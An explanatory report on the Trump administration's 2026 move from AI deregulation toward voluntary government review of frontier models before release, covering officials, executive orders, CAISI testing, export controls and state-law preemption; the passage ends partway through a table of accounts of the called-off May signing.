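# The Trump Administration's 2026 Shift from AI Deregulation to Reviewing New Models

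## The people, offices and events involved

Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in January 2025 and set out on his first day to deregulate artificial intelligence. In May 2026, reporters learned that his White House was planning for the government to review the most powerful new AI models before their public release. Did the administration reverse its position on AI regulation in 2026, and if so, why?

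Observers disagreed at the time about the size of the change. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the plans "a 180" in Goldman's (2026) *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Trump then called off the signing of one executive order and signed a more limited one on June 2. In September, The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* described that order as "largely toothless", but also reported that two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were acting as if it were mandatory. At the end of September, Trump and a group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord on safety controls, and he praised the industry's "self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

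### Terms

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The June order uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model". National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes this as a model whose cyber capabilities, such as automated hacking, pass a threshold the government sets through a classified process. A model with the world's strongest chemistry capabilities could therefore fall outside the category if its cyber capabilities were below the threshold.

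An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, on safe AI, on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. An order can bind private companies only where an existing law gives the president power over them. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to require companies training the largest models to share certain safety test results with the government.

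In a pre-release review, the government examines a model before the public can use it. Under licensing, a company may not release a model until the government gives permission. As written, the June order provides only for review. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, and the order expressly rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing. The White House finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

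Voluntary review can be mandatory in practice, because a company may not feel free to refuse a request from a government that can hurt it in other ways. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) cites a Politico report that David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's main AI adviser, warned the president in May that voluntary vetting would effectively become licensing.

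Sacks had served as a special government employee, a part-time federal official who may keep a private job. When Trump chose him, Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* that he could serve at most 130 days a year, with or without pay. He did not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, but he had to step aside from matters that could affect his holdings. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* noted that this status drew criticism because he helped write AI policy while keeping financial ties to a venture capital firm with extensive AI investments.

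The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the government. According to Goldman, it began as the US AI Safety Institute under Biden's order. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. The new administration kept the institute, restructured it and removed "safety" from its name.

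In spring 2026, the administration dismissed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, after only days in the job. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over at the end of April. Congress had approved up to $10 million in January to expand the center, but the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered it underfunded. CAISI had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, some of them on unreleased models. The government was therefore already testing such models when the press began to report a reversal.

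### The people

Trump named Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. "Czar" is an informal Washington title for someone who coordinates a subject across departments. Sacks came from the firm Craft Ventures and had raised money for Trump from technology donors. He wants as little regulation as possible. He argues that almost any guardrail would concentrate power in a few large AI companies and give China a chance to overtake the US, and that liability law already gives companies enough reason to avoid harm. In March 2026 he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* presented as a broader role. Reuters (2026) reported that the council's first members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Sacks was still advising Trump in October,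 according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

Sriram Krishnan was the senior White House policy adviser on AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described him and Sacks as key architects of the administration's agenda. A photograph in Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* shows Trump handing Krishnan a pen after signing the December 2025 order against state AI laws. By mid-June 2026, Krishnan was preparing to leave.

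Michael Kratsios stayed on as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, with the rank of Assistant to the President (Gold, 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*). The Straits Times places him with Sacks among those who think regulation would stifle innovation. His office has no regulatory powers, and an unnamed source quoted in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) dismissed it as a shop of "thinkers".

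Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the leading advocate of more oversight, although his department does not run AI testing. He took an interest after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model the company withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bessent called in Wall Street leaders to hear how exposed they felt. He later helped draft a plan for an independent AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

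Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had seldom dealt with AI before Bessent's concerns about banks got her attention. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*, which retells a Politico story, quotes an official who called her "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road", meaning that she leaned toward oversight.

The position of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, is less clear. The Straits Times describes both him and Bessent as supporters of stronger protections. In May, a source told Politico that Cairncross was "caught in the middle" between industry and security officials. In June, Axios reported a deepening clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent, whose allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. These accounts are compatible if the two men disagreed about who should be in charge and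 how fast to move, rather than about whether to act.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had the strongest tools. His department contains both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. His general view of AI risk is unclear. In June 2026 he imposed export controls on Anthropic, which looks strict. But by November Bessent was publicly criticizing Commerce for being too soft on chip exports to China, according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026).

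Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in early 2025 that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a remark that Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* cited when the May plans came out. According to The Straits Times, he was later among the officials who suggested using the Defense Production Act to make AI companies disclose information and work with national security agencies. If that is right, Vance changed his position more than anyone else named in this section.

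In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer, his second AI czar and the head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

### Timeline

The table's 2025 entries draw partly on *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026), which collects a year of White House documents. Its last entry is a meeting about the September accord, which Reuters covered in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

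| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Axios |
| July 2025 | The White House releases its AI Action Plan | Hendrix and Lennett |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Brookings |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House asks Congress to override state laws on AI development | Gold |
| March 25, 2026 | Trump appoints technology executives to his advisory council | Reuters |
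| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos and limits it to trusted partners | The Straits Times |
| Early May 2026 | Reporters reveal plans for pre-release review; CAISI announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Goldman |
| May 21, 2026 | Trump calls off the signing of an AI and cybersecurity order (the May draft) | Fortune |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs a revised version (the June order) | National Law Review |
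| Mid-June 2026 | Commerce imposes export controls on Anthropic, then lifts them in early July | The Straits Times |
| August 2026 | The White House completes its review framework but does not publish it | CBS News |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump and AI executives sign the voluntary accord | AP |
| October 4, 2026 | Trump announces the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force | CNN |
| December 3, 2026 | Officials and companies set deadlines under the accord | Reuters |

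### What each kind of evidence can show

The text of an order is a poor guide to why a president signed it. Trump opens the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by declaring that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but the order then sets up a process for reviewing new models. The opening gives the reason the White House chose to publish, and it doesn't explain why Trump refused to sign one version in May and accepted another twelve days later. White House documents also omit much of what agencies do. Hendrix and Lennett warned that their collection leaves out the Commerce Department, which handles model testing and export controls.

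Evidence about motives has to come from officials who speak to reporters anonymously. These officials may have been present when decisions were made, but they also have rivals, as well as bosses and policies to protect. They contradict each other even on small matters. When Elon Musk appeared only by video at a summit of G20 ministers in September, one source told Curi that he would have attended in person if the administration had coordinated better. Another said Musk's team had consistently preferred video.

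Reports also differ on more important matters, such as where the Pentagon official Emil Michael stood on regulation. In May, Politico's sources grouped him with those who feared too little regulation. By October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) listed him with Sacks among those wary of new rules. Michael may have changed his mind, or he may have worried all along about China getting hold of American AI, which can be a reason to support or oppose new rules.

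There are also fewer independent accounts than articles. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) is a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, and The Daily Beast summarized that same report, so the two count as one source. Press explanations for the shift often rely on these same conversations and add the reporter's own inferences.

Official denials are no more trustworthy than the leaks. In early May a White House official dismissed talk of possible executive orders as "speculation", but Trump signed one about four weeks later.

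The government's actions show how it used its powers, regardless of what its documents allowed. The June order rules out mandatory licensing, but within weeks Lutnick's export controls on Anthropic were, in Axios's judgment, "effectively creating a licensing regime". Action against one company may not amount to a policy, however. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk that spring after a dispute over military use of its models, so the export controls could reflect either a stricter approach to AI or a grudge against Anthropic. The government's treatment of Anthropic's competitors helps distinguish between these explanations. Curi reported in October, again from unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department's reviews had by then covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

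Trump's public statements on AI are easy to misread. On September 10, when reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." By then, senior officials in his administration had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. His answer is good evidence of what he wanted voters and investors to hear less than two months before the midterm elections, but much weaker evidence of what his government was preparing to do.

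## What the deregulatory policy consisted of, January 2025 to March 2026

### The Biden order and its repeal

The main federal AI rule that Trump repealed in January 2025 was a reporting requirement. Section 4.2 of the Biden order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Secretary to require information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could also help someone do serious harm.

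Such a company had to tell the government what it was training and how it protected the training from attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Until the government published its own testing guidance, this covered any tests the company had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and whether the model could copy itself or spread.

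Biden set the threshold by computing power until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster at that cutoff, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

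The reports required by Section 4.2 of Biden's order covered planned training, so officials could learn about a dangerous model before the public did. But the section did not require companies to run any test, wait for a reply from the government or hold a model back, and it gave officials no power to stop a release. As McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains, Biden's order made reporting compulsory but did not set up a review, whereas the June order created a voluntary one.

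The legal basis was also open to challenge. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, pointed out that Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a national defense law, for his authority, even though much broader worries about discrimination and lost jobs had helped motivate the order. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

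Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that he canceled together, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In March he reported the revocation to Congress in a letter that cited two emergency-powers laws (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). He probably cited them because Biden had relied on such powers in another part of the order, which told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

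Revoking an order does not undo what agencies have already done under it, so on January 23 Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to deal with those actions. The order made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy and does not contain the word "safety."

Trump told his science, AI and national security advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify whatever was, or might be, an obstacle to AI dominance. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those measures "as appropriate", and could keep the rest. Trump also gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan.

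### Vance's speech in Paris

On February 11, 2025, Vance presented the policy to foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The speech had no legal force, but it explains the administration's reasoning more fully than either of Trump's January orders. Roll Call published the transcript as *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His main objection to regulation was that it would kill a young industry and protect the companies already on top. He said those same companies were very often the ones demanding safety rules most aggressively, and that when a massive incumbent asks for such rules, political leaders should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. This argument is about motives, so it could be right even if AI turned out to be very dangerous. It doesn't address what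 to do if the danger is real and safety rules would also benefit the incumbents.

Vance's best-known line comes about halfway through the speech, in a passage on energy. After complaining that friendly countries were deindustrializing and driving reliable power off their grids, he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." It would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. The line was mostly about priorities, because he thought Europe was spending its effort on precaution when it lacked the electricity to compete.

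In less often quoted parts of the speech, Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from getting AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people". Near the end, he also described holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands but useful in the right ones. He then added that "this doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window".

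That caveat hardly amounted to a safety policy. Vance proposed no safety measures for American models, and Deseret News (2025) reported that he refused to sign the summit's final statement. But he was already worried about powerful AI reaching America's enemies. An official could agree with everything in the speech and still want the government to look closely at a model that was unusually good at hacking.

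### Chips

Trump loosened several important restrictions on selling AI chips abroad, but he did not lift all export controls on them.

In its last days the Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. That was the closest Biden came to licensing frontier models, though developers did not need a license under the rule to release them in the United States.

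On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The same day, it warned companies that using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei could violate US export controls. The 2022 and 2023 limits on chip sales to China stayed in force.

Dropping the rule mattered most to countries in the middle group, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Janet Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), wrote that the rescission and Trump's AI deals with Gulf states foreshadowed a shift from mainly restricting American technology overseas to promoting it. But Trump had not lifted the export controls, so Gulf buyers still needed permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi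 one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

The administration at first tightened controls on chip sales to China. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within Biden's export limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China, and the company warned investors that this could cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from those sales in return.

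On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China. This time the government's share would be 25%, and the newer Blackwell chips would stay off limits. The Commerce Department changed its regulations in January 2026 so that it would consider applications to sell the H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sellers also had to have the chips tested by an outside laboratory in the United States, and could ship to China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers.

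Overall, the administration moved toward allowing more chip sales. By March 2026 a Chinese company could apply to buy a chip that Biden's rules had in effect denied it, but it still needed a license and could not get Nvidia's best products. The administration never gave up export control, which is a form of compulsory licensing. In June 2026 Lutnick used the same kind of power on Anthropic's models.

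### The fight over state laws

After Trump revoked Biden's order, most of the remaining AI rules that the administration opposed were state laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one by statute (preemption), and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. Trump's allies first tried to get Congress to preempt the state laws.

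In May 2025, the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. Senators removed it after a compromise proposed by the Republican Ted Cruz failed, according to Construction Dive. The vote on July 1 was 99 to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once it was certain to fail, but the vote does show that preempting state AI laws lacked majority support in a chamber Trump's party controlled. Supporters tried again later that year with the annual defense bill and failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

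Trump then did what he could without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. He said that fifty different sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models. As an example, he cited a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he claimed might force models to produce false results.

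The order attacked state laws in several ways:

- **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with no other job than challenging state AI laws in court. It could argue, for example, that a state was unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce.
- **A list.** The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws.
- **Broadband money.** States on that list would lose access to certain federal funds for expanding internet service, as far as federal law allowed.
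- **Other grants.** Agencies were to see whether they could deny discretionary grants to states with such laws, unless those states signed a binding promise not to enforce them while the money lasted.
- **Federal standards.** The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

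None of this struck down a state law, but the threat to funding was substantial. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) estimated that $21 billion in broadband money was at stake, and expected states to argue in court that withholding it was unconstitutional coercion. Fierce Network, a telecommunications news site, compared the signed order with a draft that had circulated in November and found the broadband section unchanged, although Trump had toned down some language elsewhere.

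The order's weak point was its standard for judging state laws. Officials were to determine whether those laws conflicted with federal AI policy, but that policy was only a preference for a "minimally burdensome" national framework that did not yet exist. A court cannot easily find that a state law conflicts with a federal preference, so the task force had to rely mostly on the Constitution and existing federal rules.

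The order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI applied only to the law Trump wanted Congress to pass, which Sacks and Kratsios were to draft. The sections on lawsuits and funding contain no such exceptions, so in principle the task force could still have sued over a state's child safety law. Doing so would have been politically foolish, and Trump did write that a national framework should protect children.

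In an order meant to reduce regulation, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider making AI developers disclose information about their models. The purpose was to displace state disclosure rules, and a federal standard might well have been weaker. But it means that by December 2025, eleven months after revoking Biden's federal reporting requirement, Trump was prepared to consider a new one.

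The White House also pressured Republican state legislators. In February 2026 it told Republicans in the Utah Senate that it opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. Such efforts added to Republican anger at Sacks.

### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendations to Congress that Trump had ordered in December, under the title *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kratsios and Sacks prepared the 27 recommendations, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). Sacks's 130-day term ran out days later, so the framework is the last major statement of the policy from his time formally in charge of it.

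It would have let states continue to enforce general laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children, decide where data centers may go, and set rules for their own use of AI. States could not have regulated the development of AI or punished a developer for a crime that someone else committed with its model. If someone used a model to break into a hospital's computers, for instance, a state could have prosecuted that person but could not have penalized the developer for the break-in.

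The White House told Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI. Existing agencies would handle AI in their own fields, alongside industry-led standards. This was the clearest statement of the deregulatory position. It would end the states' general power to regulate frontier models without giving that power to a federal agency.

But the framework also called for some regulation. The White House wanted Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand what frontier models can do, and to plan for any security concerns in consultation with the developers. The national security request appeared in a section about communities and small businesses, between a point about scams and one about grants,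 which may be why it drew little notice.

The White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and has "key foreign policy and national security implications". Those are also grounds for expecting the federal government to act.

The framework contained no draft legal text and no sign that any would follow, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) added that the White House had not tied it to any bill. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Heads for Uphill Battle in Uncertain Congress* (2026) questioned its chances in Congress. One of the competing proposals came from a Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*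 (2026) calls it "sweeping legislation." By the end of March, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules.

### What the administration kept

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on June 3, announced that Lutnick would turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The institute had been an obvious candidate for abolition because it was a product of Biden's order.

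Lutnick presented this as a break with the past. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that officials had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Yet most of the work he gave the center concerned national security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the center would focus on "demonstrable risks", and his examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A 2025 NIST presentation described the center as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems.

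Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its spokesman MacKenzie called it the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The group wanted the institute to survive, so it had a reason to stress continuity, but the lists of risks largely support its claim. Biden's list of test results to report had included biological weapons and software exploits. It had also included a model's ability to copy itself, which Lutnick did not mention. The word "demonstrable" also suggests less interest in dangers not yet shown to exist.

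Trump had ordered the AI Action Plan in January, and the White House released it on July 23, 2025. The plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), was legally a list of recommended actions for federal agencies and placed no new duty directly on AI companies. Much of it was what both Sacks's critics and his supporters would have expected. It recommended that agencies find and repeal rules that held AI back, review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden, and consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding. It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The White House wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed" an onerous regulatory regime, a milder charge than Trump's later claim in the December order that Biden had tried to "paralyze" the industry.

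A section near the end, however, covers national security risks in frontier models. The White House recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of these models for such risks, working with the developers and with agencies that know about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that the most powerful models may soon create new dangers in these areas. Because American companies are ahead, it expected foreign adversaries to have models before long that could do what American models do now, so the government needed to study American models to prepare for foreign ones.

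That argument does not depend on believing that American companies are careless, so it was easier for an administration friendly to them to accept. It also supports looking at models early, since a preview loses its value with time. But the White House did not specify that evaluations should happen before release.

The plan also recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start a program with CAISI on understanding and controlling AI systems. The stated reason was that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers. Commerce was to look into using location checks to make sure advanced chips had not ended up in the wrong countries, and was to extend controls to components of chipmaking machines.

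The recommendation on biology, unlike the one on frontier models, called for a mandatory requirement. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers, to stop anyone from ordering the DNA of a dangerous pathogen. The White House wanted this requirement enforced rather than left to "voluntary attestation".

People who worried about AI risk noticed these passages at the time. LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the attention to evaluations, to standards from CAISI and to research on how models work. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in the institute's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, was pleased that the administration was "taking AI security and reliability seriously", but said success would depend on carrying the plan out. Both organizations had an interest in encouraging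 the parts of the plan they liked, but their comments came ten months before the reversal and so were not attempts to explain it.

### How complete could a reversal be?

Chowdhury's "a 180" is hard to accept as a description of the whole policy, because Trump's officials had said in July 2025 that the government should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and CAISI was already doing so before the May reports. The May 2026 plans would have surprised people who had read the whole Action Plan less than those who knew only Vance's best-known line.

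The Action Plan was a long list of recommendations with something for many different groups, so including any one of them took little commitment. The administration spent much more political effort on fighting state laws than on building up CAISI, which remained small. Judged by priorities, moving the review of frontier models from a minor item in the plan to a central subject of White House debate was a large change, even though the idea was old.

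The plan also contains a principle that is in tension with the May proposals. In a passage encouraging open models, whose weights anyone can download, the White House wrote that the decision whether and how to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer". Up to March 2026, it was willing to impose mandatory rules on chip exports and had proposed them for DNA orders and child safety, but it had not proposed letting the government block or delay an American company's release of a model at home.

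## How the review plan was reported in May 2026 and why its signing was called off

### The first reports

On May 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering government oversight of new AI models. *White House Considers Vetting A.I. Models Before They Are Released* (Mickle, Barnes and Frenkel, 2026) attributed the news to "U.S. officials and people briefed on the deliberations". The people briefed may have included some at AI companies, because officials had told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans the week before.

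According to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), which summarized the Times report, officials were discussing an executive order to create a working group of technology executives and government officials. The group would consider possible review procedures, including a formal government review. Some officials preferred a weaker arrangement that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block their release. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) added that the plan followed Britain's approach.

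The Times had mostly described a plan to set up a committee, but other outlets made the plan sound firmer than it was. AFP reported in its first sentence that the administration was "considering requiring" oversight, and Axios wrote that the White House was "preparing to become a gatekeeper" for the most powerful models.

Sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, and people involved in the talks expected an agreement within weeks at most. Axios also learned that the White House's cyber office was working on a separate framework, under which the Pentagon would have to safety-test AI models before federal, state or local governments deployed them. Because this rule would have applied to government use, a model that failed the tests could presumably still have been sold to everyone else.

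A White House official dismissed talk of an executive order as "speculation" and told the Times that Trump would announce any policy himself. Within two days, a more senior official confirmed on television that an order was under study.

### What officials said openly that week

On May 5 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said the government would evaluate models before the public could use them. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models were able to do, including what the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified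 settings. The announcement mentions no power to delay or stop a release.

News came on May 5 that three more companies had signed agreements with CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk traced the earlier agreements to August 2024, when Biden was president, and Trump's officials had renegotiated and kept them. The new agreements were therefore a smaller change from the White House's earlier approach than Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) suggested when it called them a "sharp change."

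Six days later the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's own site. The testing seems to have continued, since on May 21 NBC News' *Trump scraps signing of landmark executive order regulating AI* (2026) still described CAISI as running such evaluations. Some officials wanted to give intelligence agencies more of the work and sideline CAISI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026), a reprint of an early Washington Post story. The deletion could have resulted from that dispute or from something more routine.

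Goldman reported that on May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business the administration was studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so Hassett was describing a licensing system, and this alarmed the technology industry.

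That evening Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" on AI and cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, read her post as a rebuke to Hassett. It may have been, but people were also asking whether the administration would end its feud with Anthropic, and her post could also have been a response to that question.

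### May 20 and 21

By the third week of May, officials had a full draft order. It followed the weaker arrangement in the Times report. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, and the government would gain no power to block their release.

In the first half of that week, the White House briefed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and industry trade groups ahead of the signing. Officials including science adviser Michael Kratsios, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House staff secretary Will Scharf also briefed David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March. Sacks told them he could accept the order but wanted a shorter window, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a syndicated copy of the Washington Post's fullest account.

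Many in the industry also wanted a shorter window. Three people told Politico that industry officials had asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14 (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). On Wednesday, May 20, the day before the ceremony, one person told the Post that companies were expected to commit to roughly two weeks, so the length of the review was apparently still unsettled.

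The published accounts give few clock times, but most of the sequence is clear.

On Wednesday afternoon, a list of invited executives began to circulate. The White House was asking the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to come to the Oval Office the next afternoon, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Many of the guests lived in California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send lower-ranking executives instead of their chief executives.

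Officials kept arguing late into Wednesday night about how much the order would burden companies. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks began to raise concerns that night, including that the voluntary system might one day become mandatory.

Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning. At an Oval Office event about refrigerants, Trump told reporters that he had postponed the signing. Politico places these remarks in the morning as well.

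The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. In an email to the guests, it apologized for the inconvenience and promised details about a future date.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China in AI and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also quotes him saying that the order "could have been a blocker".

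Trump did not say which aspects he disliked. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that one technology industry source had two complaints besides the 90-day window. The source questioned why the Treasury would lead efforts to find and fix security flaws, which the government's cybersecurity agency and NIST usually do. The source also found it unclear whether a company that had given its model to the American government could let an allied government test it during the same 90 days. Neither complaint has much to do with China, the reason Trump gave.

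### Who changed Trump's mind?

Within a day or so, reporters had published several versions of what happened. Semafor described a broader industry campaign. In September the Wall Street Journal published a reconstruction, which Mint republished.

| Account | Who turned Trump against signing | When | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Politico | Sacks, with some other industry leaders also opposed | Thursday morning | A senior White House official and two other people |
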